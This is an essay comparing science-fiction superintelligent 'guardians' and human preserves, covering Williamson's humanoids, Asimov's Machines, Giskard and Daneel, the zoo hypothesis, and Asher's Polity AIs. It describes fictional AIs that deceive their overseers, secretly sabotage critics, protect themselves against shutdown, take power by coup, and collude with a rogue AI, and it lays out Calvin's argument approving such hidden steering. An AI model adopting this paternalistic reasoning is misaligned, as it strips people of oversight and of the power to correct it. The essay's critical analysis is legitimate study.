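# Human preserves and non-interfering superintelligences in science fiction

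## What a human preserve is, and how to test one

A human preserve, in science fiction, is a place or way of life that people keep only because a far more capable mind chooses not to take it away. Isaac Asimov, Iain M. Banks, Neal Asher, Charles Stross and Dan Simmons all wrote stories or novels based on some form of the idea, and a version of it is law in *Star Trek*. These preserves differ greatly in how they work and in whether the people inside govern themselves or only seem to. Some seem able to last for ages, while others would end if the mind changed its decision.

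Five terms make the cases easier to compare. A superintelligence is a mind, usually artificial, that far exceeds humans at almost every intellectual task. The robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) all share one, a single brain that knows what happens on many worlds and never sleeps or forgets. The guardian is the more powerful mind or society whose restraint makes a human domain possible, whatever its motive. It need not be a machine. In *Star Trek* it is Starfleet, whose explorers come upon peoples with much simpler technology. The preserve is whatever the guardian leaves to humans and could take back, such as the shabby garage apartment that Williamson's robots may not enter. Non-interference is a guardian's policy of not altering what humans do or decide within their own domain. Starfleet, for example, forbids its crews to disturb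 the natural development of the planets they find. The people on those planets are aliens, but they are in the same position as humans in the other stories. A technology ceiling is a limit that a guardian, or the physics of the setting, puts on what humans can build. Williamson's robots impose one when they ban science because laboratories can manufacture danger.

### A guardian that leaves almost nothing alone

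"With Folded Hands" describes the opposite of a preserve, which makes the later cases easier to judge. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers, finds a new shop on his way home, run by small black robots called humanoids. Their one order, which they call the Prime Directive, is to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. (The *Star Trek* rule of the same name came about twenty years later.) They offer every household a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for full service. Underhill refuses. His bank stops lending to him, humanoids replace the cashiers and the police, and one of them soon drives a bulldozer into the walls of his agency.

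Under the order, the humanoids forbid more at home every week. Only they can open the new windows or work the bathroom taps, because a person might fall out or drown. They take the kitchen knives, sewing needles and car from Underhill's wife, Aurora. She turns to novels, but the humanoids remove those too, because the books are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. They also take away sweets, because extra weight shortens life. The Kirkus review of *The Humanoids*, a volume that combines the story with its later sequel, summarizes the result as a ban on anything dangerous, exciting or new.

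Underhill's daughter Gay wants to be a great musician, and the humanoids willingly teach her the violin. She gives it up, without any ban, because she will never play as well as her teacher. A gentler guardian could return the knives, the car and the novels and still leave Gay discouraged if it kept playing the violin around her.

The humanoids mean well, and Williamson gives no hint otherwise. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads the story as a reply to Asimov, who had set out his Three Laws of Robotics five years earlier. On this reading, Williamson took a different view of the kindly robot rather than returning to the old hostile one. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* compares the humanoids' rules with Asimov's and finds the same basic points in both. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm,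 and it outranks the duty to obey.

The words about inaction matter most here, because a robot that sees a risk and stands aside has broken the law. So a guardian can't keep a preserve if its makers have ordered it to prevent all harm. Somebody in the preserve will climb a cliff or start a war, and the guardian has to be willing to let it happen.

### The rooms over the garage

Williamson puts one small preserve inside this world. Aurora has let the apartment over the garage to Sledge, a sick old traveller who invented the humanoids. On the planet Wing IV he had discovered a new physical force, others had made weapons of it, and the war that followed killed nearly everything there. He then designed robots that nobody could use for war or crime, and to be sure of that he made their central brain proof against human tampering, including his own. When he saw what the humanoids had done to people's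 lives, he tried to change the order, and they put him on a ship and told him never to return. They treated other people who resisted with surgery, drugs and hypnosis until they were content.

But Sledge had wired an exemption for himself into the brain. The humanoids may not touch him, enter wherever he is or interfere with his freedom of action unless he asks. So the apartment keeps its cracked plaster and a door that a man can open by himself. He and Underhill build a device there to destroy the brain by sending a beam to Wing IV, 109 light-years away, that would detonate the planet's seas.

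They switch it on, but the robots outside the window keep working. Then one of them snaps the bolt on the door, walks in against Sledge's order and disables the machine. It explains that his exemption ranks below the Prime Directive. The humanoids had known about the project and had shielded the brain against it. They let him finish because they wanted the device. Their power plants run on heavy metals, which are in limited supply, and Sledge's process will give them unlimited energy to serve people "on every world of every star".

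Sledge collapses. Now that the danger has passed, the humanoids must respect his exemption again, so the one in the room stands motionless while he struggles for breath. It helps him only after he gives up the exemption. The next day Underhill finds him in hospital with a bandaged head, cheerfully praising whoever designed the humanoids. The humanoids say they have removed a tumour that gave him hallucinations. Underhill knows this is a lie and is terrified of the same operation, so he tells the robot driving him home that he is perfectly happy. He sits with his hands folded on his knees, with nothing left to do.

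Robert Silverberg closed his anthology *Men and Machines* with the story and introduced it as an inquiry into the nature of happiness. It also shows how little a person can learn about a preserve from inside it, since Sledge built his guardian himself and still misunderstood what it was doing.

### Four guardians that look alike from inside

Before the bolt broke, Sledge's rooms were quiet and the robots stayed out of them. At least four different policies would have looked the same to him.

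The guardian might do nothing. Wars, discoveries and bad harvests would then happen as they would have without it, and people would fall ill with no one to cure them, as Sledge learned on the floor of his apartment.

A guardian might act only at the border, where it turns back ships, keeps outsiders away, or stops one kind of experiment, and leave everything else to the residents. Most people never go near the border, so they never learn it exists. Those who do go near it may see only an engine that failed or an expedition that did not come back.

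A guardian that steers unseen is much harder to detect. Under this disguised management, people hold elections, run businesses and seem to govern themselves, but the guardian controls the outcomes it cares about by adjusting what people see or what reaches them. A steered history should contain fewer disasters than chance would produce, but the residents can't test for this because they have no other history to compare with theirs.

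Or the guardian might exploit the people it leaves alone, because they do or make something useful to it. Such people may live very well, since the guardian, like a farmer with a herd, has good reason to keep them healthy. The residents therefore can't tell from their comfort why they have it.

A single preserve can also mix policies. Officially, the humanoids left Sledge alone unless he threatened the brain, but in practice they were harvesting his invention. Readers learn this because Williamson reveals it in the last pages. Most writers in this tradition also show readers what the superintelligence is doing, but the characters usually lack that information.

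### The zoo hypothesis

Astronomers have a version of the same problem, known as the Fermi paradox. If intelligent life is common in the universe, it is odd that nobody has seen any sign of it. John A. Ball, a radio astronomer at MIT's Haystack Observatory, offered an answer in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), a paper in the journal *Icarus*. He proposed that intelligent life may be almost everywhere, and that its failure to interact with us makes sense if the others "have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo".

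According to Universe Today, people searching for alien intelligence usually assumed that life emerges wherever conditions allow, that many places allow it, and that aliens exist without our knowing. Ball accepted these assumptions but disputed another, that the aliens want to talk. IFLScience's *The Zoo Hypothesis* quotes him calling his proposal the antithesis of that idea, and compares the proposal to the way people set aside land as nature reserves.

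The word "zoo" in Ball's title is slightly misleading. Zookeepers feed the animals, treat their illnesses and decide which of them breed, which is roughly what the humanoids do in Two Rivers. In a wilderness area, the animals find their own food and die in accidents, and the wardens mostly watch the fence. Ball's abstract mentions both a zoo and a wilderness area, but the wilderness area better fits the silence he wanted to explain. He also considered a darker variant in which the keepers run experiments on humanity, and called it morbid and grotesque. Nothing visible from Earth would distinguish this variant from the original hypothesis, so his distaste is no reason to think it false.

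*The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen, 2015) quotes a prediction that Ball drew from his hypothesis: "we shall never find them because they do not want to be found". This makes the hypothesis hard to test. A clear signal from another civilization would count heavily against it, but the silence so far fits it exactly as well as it fits an empty galaxy. Ball's aliens also have the technology to make sure that we do not find them, and they presumably use it, so even this very pure form of non-interference involves continuously controlling what humans know.

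### Five questions for every case

Since the view from inside settles so little, it helps to ask about the structure of an arrangement instead of its atmosphere. Five questions do most of the work:

1. Who can revoke the arrangement?
2. What do the humans know about it?
3. What can they decide against the guardian's wish?
4. Can they leave, or catch up?
5. What does the guardian gain by holding back?

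Sledge's exemption looks very strong on the matter of revocation. He wrote it himself, and he wrote it into the relays of the guardian's brain, which is a better guarantee than any treaty. It failed because the Prime Directive stood above it and the humanoids alone judged when the two conflicted. They set it aside on Wing IV when he tried to reach the relays, and again in the apartment. So it is not enough to ask who granted a preserve, or whether the guardian has promised to keep it. One has to ask who interprets the promise. (Philosophers who understand freedom as non-domination, the absence of anyone's unchecked power over you, would add that Sledge was unfree even while the door stayed shut.)

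What people can do about their position depends on what they know about it. They cannot bargain with a guardian they have never heard of, or prepare for it to change its mind. Under Ball's hypothesis, humans know nothing about their position. Sledge knew his guardian better than anyone alive, but he did not know it was watching him work, so he unknowingly spent his last strength building it a power supply.

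A guardian can allow thousands of choices that it does not mind, so only a choice it would rather people did not make tests the arrangement. Sledge could let his dinner go cold and work himself half to death, while Underhill, across the yard, could not get a door knob. That freedom was real and worth keeping, but Sledge made one choice that his guardians opposed on Wing IV and another in the apartment, and lost both times. In Ball's zoo, as far as anyone can tell, no such choice has ever come up. The bare hypothesis leaves open whether the keepers would let human ships settle among the stars.

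A person can escape a preserve by leaving it or by catching up with the superintelligence, and Sledge tried both. He moved from planet to planet for nearly fifty years, but the humanoids always followed. On several worlds he also published his physics, hoping to make people strong enough to resist. This made the humanoids come too soon, because under the Prime Directive people who have learned a dangerous science need the most protection. Catching up has another difficulty, which Williamson does not address. A baseline human is a person without major genetic, cybernetic or digital enhancement, and someone who has become the equal of a superintelligence is probably no longer one. In some of the stories, people are free to leave the preserve, but only if they stop being baseline humans.

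The remaining test is the guardian's reason for holding back, because restraint is likely to last only as long as the reason for it does. A guardian that values human independence for its own sake will hold back in bad years as well as good ones, unless its values change. One that is studying people may stop holding back when the study is finished. Ball's aliens might be conserving us as people conserve a forest, or might think contact too risky to be worth it, and their restraint would end differently in each case. The humanoids' reason is known because they told Sledge what they had wanted from him. By his account, they were efficient but not creative, and they needed an invention they could not make. They left him alone while he worked on it and came through the door on the evening it was finished.

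## Hidden steering by Asimov's Machines

Williamson's humanoids took people's freedom away openly. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", which the same magazine printed three years later, machines under very similar orders may have done so without anyone noticing. People still use kitchen knives, run factories and hold office, and the economy has never been better, but a few managers lose their positions. The characters debate whether those managers were careless, disloyal or victims of the machines. They conclude that the machines were responsible, which makes the story a classic case of disguised management.

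### The Three Laws

Asimov's robots obey three rules, which he first printed together in "Runaround" (1942):

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

Asimov traced the words about inaction to "The Latest Decalogue", a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough about people who keep the commandment against killing but feel no duty to keep anyone alive. The laws are ranked, with self-protection last, so a robot must walk into a fire if a person orders it to or if a child is inside.

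### Four Regions and their failures

"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), is set in 2052, when a federation governs the Earth through four Regions (Eastern, Tropic, European and Northern). Each Region has a Machine, an enormous robot brain without a body, which uses economic data to work out what to produce and where. Nobody has to obey the Machines, but people follow them because doing so has ended unemployment, shortages and, so far, war.

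The Machines are not quite superintelligences. Hiram Mackenzie, who runs the Northern Region, points out that they can't replace the buyers who grade cotton by feeling a tuft of it, because nobody knows exactly what the buyers are testing for. But their economic planning is far beyond what humans can check. Engineers used each brain to help design a more complicated one, and after ten such steps they can no longer follow the result.

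Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried by some small failures. World Steel has made 20,000 long tons too much. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are producing too little, and a food plant at Tientsin is laying people off. None of this does much damage, but Machines that cannot err should not produce such failures at all. Byerley calls in Susan Calvin, the leading expert on robot psychology. (Calvin believes that Byerley is himself a robot passing as a man. When he died he had his body atomized, so nobody could ever prove it.)

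Byerley has already considered the obvious causes. When he asked whether the Machines might be faulty, Vincent Silver, research director at U.S. Robots, insisted that they correct themselves but admitted that no human could check them. Byerley then had the steel problem put to the Machine again, along with the actual outcome, and asked it to explain the difference. It answered, "The matter admits of no explanation." Mackenzie ruled out the possibility that somebody was feeding it false data, because a Machine tests every figure against all its other data and would refuse to plan Iowa's farming around an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit.

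So Byerley concludes that the Machines' answers are right and that people are ignoring them on purpose. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful men, mostly Northerners, who hate being "the Machine's office-boy". He finds members close to most of the failures.

| Failure | Link with the Society | What the members lose |
|---|---|---|
| An iodine plant in the Eastern Region goes under | Rama Vrasayana, who ran it, is a member | He becomes an engineer at the rival plant, with less pay and responsibility |
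| The Mexican Canal runs late | Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge, is a member | His post |
| Almaden's mercury output falls | At least one of the men concerned at Consolidated Cinnabar, the owner, is a member | The company is selling the mines to local Spaniards |
| World Steel overproduces | Five directors are members | Calvin expects them to lose their grip on the industry |

The layoffs at Tientsin do not fit the pattern. Nobody in the story ties them to the Society, and they may have happened for the reason given locally, which is that the plant grows yeast for a public whose tastes keep changing. Byerley still decides to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts and make future applicants swear that they do not belong to it.

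### Calvin's inference

Calvin tells him that the ban will fail, because nobody can disobey a Machine in a way that makes any difference. When a manager departs from its advice, his departure becomes data for the next problem. To put invented numbers on it, suppose a director always makes a tenth more steel than the Machine advises. If the world needs 110,000 tons, the Machine advises 100,000, the director overshoots as usual, and the right amount comes out. A failure that gets through must therefore be one that the Machine allowed for. Her argument about why it would do so runs as follows:

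1. The Machines work for humanity as a whole, so for them the First Law forbids harming humanity or letting it come to harm.
2. Economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else.
3. The likeliest future cause of disruption is the destruction of the Machines.
4. The Machines must therefore protect themselves first.
5. The Society is the one threat left, so they must ease its members out of positions of influence and hurt each of them as little as possible.

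The Three Laws rank self-protection last, but the Machines in effect put it first. Nobody has rewritten the Laws; the Machines protect themselves as a means of obeying the First Law. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper that treats the human power to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, cites the story together with "With Folded Hands". The Machines' goal is benevolent, yet they still have a reason to weaken the people who might switch them off.

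Byerley should be more suspicious of two steps in Calvin's reasoning. She moves from "a human being" to "humanity" with no argument except that the Machines serve everyone, and only this move permits them to hurt Villafranca. Her claim that losing the Machines would be dangerous is plausible, but mainly because of what they have done. In about ten years of planning, the Eastern Region's Machine has helped expand the yeast industry twentyfold, and 1.7 billion people rely on the Region's food plants. As the Machines manage better, losing them would do more harm, and they may do more to prevent it.

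### How a Machine could remove an engineer

Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, only half remembers the Villafranca affair. A canal caved in, and as far as he recalls nobody died. His people later ran Villafranca's original data and assumptions through the Machine again and got different answers from the ones Villafranca had used, which didn't account for the effect of heavy rain on the sides of the cut. Villafranca protested that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. Ngoma's office offered him a lower post, and he quit.

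If Calvin is right, Villafranca was telling the truth. The Machine gave him figures that would fail, presumably after working out that the collapse would kill no one, and gave the correct figures to the people who checked. It did not have to arrange his removal, because his superiors demoted him themselves. They did so because letting a mistake pass would be bad for discipline, and they thought they were being fair. Ngoma, the head of the regional government, remembered Villafranca's accurate complaint as an excuse, partly because he assumed that a member of the Society would naturally blame the Machine.

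Calvin admits that she is guessing, from a lifetime's experience with robots, and the evidence for her guess is thin. Byerley's theory also predicts that the Society's members will do badly, because people who ignore good advice usually do. Villafranca's protest fits Calvin's theory better than Byerley's, though the engineer may have forgotten about the rain and then denied it. Vrasayana's case also fits her theory better. The Machine let a more efficient plant open in the same city as his and never warned him to modernize or merge, which surprised the Region's administrator.

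### Why kindness would require a secret

Byerley asks how knowing the explanation could hurt anyone. Calvin answers that if she is right, the Machines are deciding humanity's future, and that learning this might make people unhappy and wound their pride. A Machine must not make people unhappy, so it must not tell them. She points out that the Machine refused to admit an explanation, but never claimed that there was none or that it could not find one.

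Susan Calvin had used the same reasoning in an earlier story, "Evidence" (1946). She told Byerley that a robot in public office would make an ideal ruler and would leave after a decent term, because it would hurt people to learn that a robot had ruled them. The Machines have no term of office, so they hide a rule that continues rather than one that has ended.

Nothing in the argument seems to stop the concealment from growing. Byerley, who heads the world government, asked directly, but even an order to tell the truth would fail because the First Law outranks the Machines' duty to obey. The rule that a Machine must keep harm to individuals to a minimum protects Vrasayana's livelihood, but it doesn't limit how much the Machine may hide. The more people would hate a plan, the more the news would hurt them, and the stronger the Machines' duty to keep it secret. Calvin herself says people might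 be happier in a farming society with less culture and fewer people, or in one ruled by caste. If so, she says, the Machines must take them there, "preferably without telling us", since people would fight the change.

One could try to derive a limit on hidden steering from the First Law. If deception harms people even when they never discover it, a Machine has to count that harm against the benefits of secrecy. Calvin does not count it, because she measures harm in unhappiness and hurt pride, and an undiscovered secret causes neither. A Machine that did count it would still weigh the harm and benefits alone, and nobody could check its result.

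Because the Machines act in secret, humans also can't confirm that they are kind. A Machine that had gone wrong could refuse to explain itself in the same words and get rid of its critics in the same way. Calvin trusts the Machines because she trusts the First Law, but Silver says that no human can inspect the brains that are supposed to contain that law.

In the story, Calvin works out the secret, tells Byerley, and years later tells a young journalist. The Machines do nothing to prevent this. Perhaps they judged that Calvin, who openly prefers robots to people, and Byerley, who is probably a robot, would mind knowing it less than most people.

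### Byerley's alarm and Calvin's approval

Byerley calls the idea horrible. He says that if Calvin is right, the Society for Humanity is right too, and mankind has lost its say in its own future. The Machines are pushing aside the people who noticed this, and can do the same to anyone else who notices. Even with good intentions, the Machines may have misjudged what is good for people. If so, no election, strike or new law will correct them, because they treat each of these as more data and plan around it.

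*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists the inability to set or re-set goals and goal misalignment as separate ways of losing control, and considers both for humanity as a whole. This distinction helps Byerley's case. Calvin can answer the worry about misalignment by saying that the First Law makes the Machines pursue what is good for people, but that doesn't answer Byerley's complaint that people can no longer choose a different goal.

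Societies could also reach this position even if no machine plots it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes control slipping away through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money, until nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. Byerley's administrators have already given up much of their control. Ching Hso-lin in Shanghai calls his job largely a sinecure. Madame Szegeczowska in Geneva compares life in Europe to life in Greece under Rome, which she calls restful and "a sort of death". Ngoma says the Tropics could do without their Machine if they had to, but on Calvin's theory that Machine has just removed his canal engineer.

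Calvin thinks it may be wonderful that the Machines steer humanity's future. She argues that people never had a say in it, because they were always at the mercy of the climate, war and economic forces they did not understand. If nobody was in control before, the Machines have taken no control away, and they have ended famine. So far, they have damaged only a few careers. Human control looks worse, because the Machines treated members of a political society more gently than Byerley meant to. He is a decent and intelligent leader, but he responded to some surplus steel by planning to ban the society and impose an oath, which he admitted would mean giving up some civil liberties.

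Asimov seems to have leaned toward her view. SFRA Review's *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* argues that his fiction presents political centralization as good and perhaps inevitable. It quotes an essay in which he reasons that someone is bound to govern him, either a faraway official or a local bully, and concludes "I vote for the distant bureaucrat". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered a related idea in a 2012 paper that *The Veto Variable* also cites. He asked whether humanity should build a "Global AI Nanny" to delay the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, until people understood it better. People who decided to build such a nanny would know it was there, whereas Asimov's Machines steer humanity in secret.

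Unlike the climate, to which Calvin compares them, the Machines learn from people's attempts to resist them and adjust to defeat those attempts. People slowly learned to store grain and build dikes because the weather did not adapt in this way. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live has good reason to side with Calvin as long as the First Law holds, but someone who cares about non-domination has to side with Byerley, however well the Machines manage things.

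### The report that the Machines retired

Asimov returned to the Machines in "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), set more than a century after Calvin's death and later collected in *The Complete Robot*. Keith Harriman, who now directs research at U.S. Robots, tells a robot called George Ten that the Machines solved the ecological problems that threatened society and then "phased themselves out". They had reasoned that if they stayed they would become a crutch, which would harm people and so violate the First Law.

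Guardians in this tradition rarely give up their power voluntarily, but Asimov had a precedent in "The Machine", which John W. Campbell, his editor at Astounding, had published in 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart. According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a human-like race in the story builds a thinking machine and sets it to design better versions of itself. Eventually this produces a machine that meets all their basic needs. They lose the ability to look after themselves and start treating it as a god, so it leaves the planet to let them learn to live independently again.

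Campbell's machine leaves during the story, but Asimov never shows the Machines shutting down. The only account comes from Harriman, an employee of the company that built them, who describes it in a few sentences a century later. Other characters partly support him. Maxwell Robertson, who controls the company, thinks the Machines steered mankind for a generation, and Gunnar Eisenmuth, an official who dislikes robots, does not dispute that they ended the crisis. Nothing in the plot hints that the Machines are still running, so the plain reading is that they are gone.

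"The Evitable Conflict" gives some reason to doubt that the Machines really stopped. Machines that had to hide their steering could also have hidden that it continued, and Harriman would have said the same thing either way. The two stories also disagree about the Machines' purpose. In the 1950 story they prevent economic disruption and war, while the 1974 story emphasizes ecology. Calvin had feared losing the Machines more than anything, yet by Harriman's account their shutdown caused no catastrophe. The stories can be reconciled if the First Law required the Machines to protect themselves while people needed them and to shut down once people did not. But the Machines alone judged when that moment had come, so people had no more say in ending the Machines' rule than they had during it.

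Harriman thinks the Machines were wrong to go, because their departure strengthened the public's fear that robots would replace people. By his time people distrust almost every invention, and the government has given U.S. Robots two years to shut down. He asks George Ten, a new kind of robot built to judge which humans are fit to give orders, how to save the company. George Ten suggests making robot birds, bees and worms to manage the ecology, each too simple to need the Three Laws. Eisenmuth is delighted, and Harriman takes the credit.

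He then puts George Ten in storage beside an earlier model, George Nine, and the two robots whisper to each other for a month. Their makers had designed them to judge people by mind, character and knowledge and to disregard outward form. The robots decide that by this standard they are human beings, and better ones than the rest, so the Three Laws require robots to put them first. George Ten had proposed the robot animals so that people would get used to robots and one day accept the Georges too. The story ends with both waiting, convinced that they and their successors must dominate. The Machines could give up their own power, but they could not stop people from building something else that might take it. In his introduction, Asimov calls the tale "clearly a Robot-as-Menace story".

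### The Zeroth Law and Daneel's long stewardship

Asimov's later robots remained active. *Robots and Empire* (1985) names the rule that Calvin had worked out for the Machines the Zeroth Law, because it outranks the other laws. It forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. According to Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel*, R. Daneel Olivaw, a robot who looks exactly like a man, arrives at the law by thinking about the dying words of his friend Elijah Baley.

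His companion Giskard, a robot who can read and alter minds, is the first to act on it. Giskard wants humanity to spread to new planets and, as Fandom's *R. Giskard Reventlov* relates, once reprogrammed some of Earth's robots to make its officials more favourable to colonization. Near the end of the novel, he stops one enemy of Earth, Amadiro, from starting a plan to destroy the planet, but then lets another, Mandamus, go ahead with a slower version. According to TV Tropes' *Robots and Empire*, Mandamus sets his device to take 150 years, and Giskard allows it in the hope that people will leave Earth and settle the galaxy.

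The victims of this reasoning lose their jobs in the 1950 story, whereas in the 1985 novel everyone on Earth has to leave the planet. Calvin had assured Byerley that a Machine could do only minimal harm, and only to save a greater number, but the minimal harm can be enormous when the greater number is everyone who might ever live in the galaxy.

Giskard cannot be sure that he has done good rather than harm, and the doubt shuts down his brain. This is the closest Asimov comes to a built-in limit on the Zeroth Law, but it does not last. Giskard uses his final moments to pass his mental powers to Daneel, who, as Wikipedia's *R. Daneel Olivaw* explains, slowly adapts to the new law with much less risk of destroying himself. The two robots had also imagined psychohistory, a science that would replace doubt with calculation by predicting the behaviour of very large populations. The mathematician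 Hari Seldon develops it thousands of years later. Daneel meanwhile manipulates the galaxy with the help of other robots, and survives for twenty thousand years by replacing his parts as they wear out.

During part of that time, Daneel holds high office in the Galactic Empire under the false name Eto Demerzel. *Prelude to Foundation* (1988) begins with an encyclopedia entry on the Emperor Cleon I, whose reign was a "curious interval of quiet" in a troubled age. Historians have noticed the unusual calm that hidden steering should leave behind, but they credit it to Demerzel's ability as Cleon's chief of staff.

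In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set centuries after Seldon, a traveller named Golan Trevize finds Daneel and asks him how a robot decides what injures humanity as a whole. Daneel admits that in practice the robots could never tell. They could judge an injury to a person, but humanity is an abstraction. After steering people for thousands of years by a rule he could not apply, Daneel had begun to change them to fit it. He tried to make humanity less abstract by creating Gaia, a planet whose inhabitants share a single collective mind.

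## Open AI rule in Neal Asher's Polity

The artificial intelligences in Neal Asher's Polity novels rule openly, unlike Asimov's Machines, which hid their rule to spare people's pride. The Polity is an interstellar state whose citizens can live for centuries and want for very little, and most of them seem content. They know that a mind called Earth Central is in charge, and they cannot vote it out.

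### The Quiet War

In *The Ever Expanding Polity* (2020), an overview on his blog, The Skinner, Asher explains how the AIs took power. Early in the age of space travel, governments and large corporations divide the solar system between them, and all of them use AI for gain. A scientist called Iverus Skaidon links his mind directly to an AI, the Craystein Computer, and invents faster-than-light travel just before the link burns his mind out. Groups of colonists leave for other stars, many of them frozen in their ships. Soon afterwards the AIs decide they have had enough and take over in what Asher calls a "relatively bloodless coup", later known as the Quiet War. The AIs then guide a second wave of settlers outward, and these settlers often encounter the first wave.

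A passage in Asher's novel *Brass Man* (2005) treats even the word "war" as too dramatic for the AIs' slow takeover of political and military power. It says that people had long despised their human leaders and soon noticed that the AIs ran everything better. It adds that revolutions are hard to start among people who are "extremely comfortable and well off".

Nobody in either account agrees to be ruled by AIs. People whose comfort keeps them from rebelling have not chosen their rulers, though they may well prefer them to the previous ones.

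### A gate and a governor

Skaidon's technology also gave the Polity the runcible, a gate for instant travel between worlds. A resident AI controls each gate, and according to TV Tropes' *The Polity*, a fan-written guide, no planet can be a member without one.

The first chapter of *Line War* (2008) shows the consequences on Klurhammon, a farming planet of two million people. They like their small society and distrust the rest of the Polity, so they claim that their population is too small to justify a runcible gate. The narrator remarks, "It was not their decision to make", and the gate arrives anyway. The AI that runs it becomes in effect the planet's governor. Hardly any visitors come, some of the farmers' products earn more than before, and the objections die away, so the episode repeats the Quiet War on a small scale.

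Earth Central ranks above the planetary governors. TV Tropes describes the Polity as a democracy for only a few of the ruling AIs, who can vote only when Earth Central lets them.

Humans still decide a good deal. Klurhammon's farmers keep their business, their customs and their coolness towards strangers. Elsewhere people rebuild their bodies or wire their brains into the data network, and many can choose when to die because medicine has almost stopped ageing. Some become haimans, humans partly combined with AI, and so partly catch up with their rulers, but they must give up being baseline humans. None of these choices troubles the AIs, but they did oppose the decision by Klurhammon's people to refuse the gate, and they got their way.

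A planet that relies on a runcible also relies on whoever runs it. In *Gridlinked* (2001), the first novel about the agent Ian Cormac, a runcible disaster on the planet Samarkand kills thirty thousand people and starts an ice age there. The disaster was an attack on the Polity, but it suggests how little force an AI would need to punish a disobedient planet.

### Worlds beyond the Line

The Polity's border, called the Line, is stable in some places and still moving outward in others. Descendants of early colonists live beyond it, along with later human and AI emigrants. People can leave the Polity, but it may catch up with them, as Williamson's humanoids did with Sledge when he fled from planet to planet.

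Officially, the Polity does not interfere with other governments, but TV Tropes lists some large exceptions. Polity citizens may arm foreign rebels as long as the equipment is not military grade, and even equipment that Polity civilians consider obsolete is better than anything outside the Polity. Quasi-legal groups arm rebels in the hope of forcing the Polity to step in and absorb the planet. If someone harms a Polity citizen, Earth Central Security, the AIs' military and intelligence service, drops the rule altogether.

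In *The Line of Polity* (2003), the priestly rulers of the planet Masada live in orbiting habitats and keep the people on the surface in brutal agricultural slavery. Barely trained rebels defeat them with Polity equipment, including small medical robots that can reattach a limb in minutes. A synopsis on Worlds Without End calls Masada "a world about to be subsumed". A state that lets its citizens equip a rebellion and then takes in the planet has interfered, even if the slaves had every reason to welcome the change.

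Other planets have looser ties to the Polity. Spatterjay, where sailors on primitive ships cross a sea full of predators, is a ward of the Polity rather than a member, which makes it the nearest thing to a preserve in the series. In *Hilldiggers* (2007), the Polity sends an ambassador to two planets that have recently been at war, while one of its drones secretly watches them.

A member world can apparently leave the Polity, and according to TV Tropes, two have done so. A theocracy took over the first and attacked a Polity city with an antimatter bomb, and the Polity destroyed it. The second came back eighty years later as a world of tribal primitives.

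Cormac does much of the AIs' work in such places. As a young man, he helps restore order on planets ruined by alien bombardment. Later he hunts terrorists, investigates the Samarkand disaster and goes to Masada. His brain has been linked to the AIs' network for so long that he is losing touch with ordinary human feeling, and he gives up the link during the Samarkand mission. Earth Central chooses his assignments, so for most of the series it also determines which parts of a problem he sees.

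### The case for the AIs and the separatists' case against them

The main defense of AI rule in the books is its results. Human government had produced the corporate wars, and according to TV Tropes, some early colonists left partly to avoid becoming test subjects for the next doomsday weapon. Under the AIs, people are rich, healthy and mostly safe. An AI has no obvious use for a bribe, so ordinary corruption should be rarer.

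The war against the prador supports the argument more strongly. The prador, giant armoured aliens who refuse to use AI, attack the Polity without warning. Writing about The Skinner, Asher describes ruined solar systems, exploded suns and billions of dead. The Polity retreats until its AIs can build warships in enormous factory stations, and then it begins to win. Under human control, it would probably have lost. But the AIs' own transport system had left the Polity exposed, because its people travelled mostly by runcible and so it had too few warships when the war began.

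Separatists want their worlds to leave the Polity and be free of its ruling AIs. No human elected Earth Central or can remove it, and if it changes its mind about what people are for, they will have to live with the result. This objection from non-domination applies even if the AIs govern well and provide cheap medicine. The right to resign from the Polity answers part of it, but only for planets where most people want to leave. Separatists on other planets can leave only by emigrating.

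Asher does not make the separatists easy to like. Their best-known leader, Arian Pelter, is a terrorist who travels with Mr Crane, a murderous brass android, and fans on TV Tropes call Pelter psychotic, arrogant and stupid. The same fans think Asher repeatedly argues that an AI dictatorship is better than anything humans could run. That may be his opinion, but he said on The Skinner that he only wanted a far future in which he could tell any story, and the Polity grew without much more of a plan than that. The fate of the two worlds that left can't show whether AI rule is better, because Asher decided what would happen to them.

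### What Earth Central did

*Line War* gives the separatists much better evidence than Pelter had. The enemy is Erebus, an AI that once controlled the Polity dreadnought *Trafalgar* and deserted after the prador war. It used Jain technology, the relics of a vanished alien race, to merge with other AIs, some against their will. This technology gives its users great power while taking control of them, and it has already ruined several civilizations, including the one that made it.

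In the first chapter, one of Erebus's ships reaches Klurhammon, where the farmers had never wanted an AI governor. The governor has seconds to report to Earth Central, which tells it to leave. It replies that its world was supposed to be "of no tactical importance", and adds, "I'll stay and do what I can for them." It fires its few weapons and is destroyed almost at once, along with fifty thousand people in the city.

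Erebus's attacks in *Line War* are clearing a way to Earth, though they look aimless and the Polity's AIs seem only to react to them. Cormac, who had begun to doubt the ruling AIs in the previous novel, follows the clues. According to a review by Bookstooge on the novel's LibraryThing page, he concludes that Earth Central has colluded with Erebus ever since Erebus first found its Jain nodes, the seeds from which Jain technology grows. Earth Central justified this on the grounds that humanity was stagnating. Millions of people, and possibly billions, have died as a result, and Cormac kills Earth Central.

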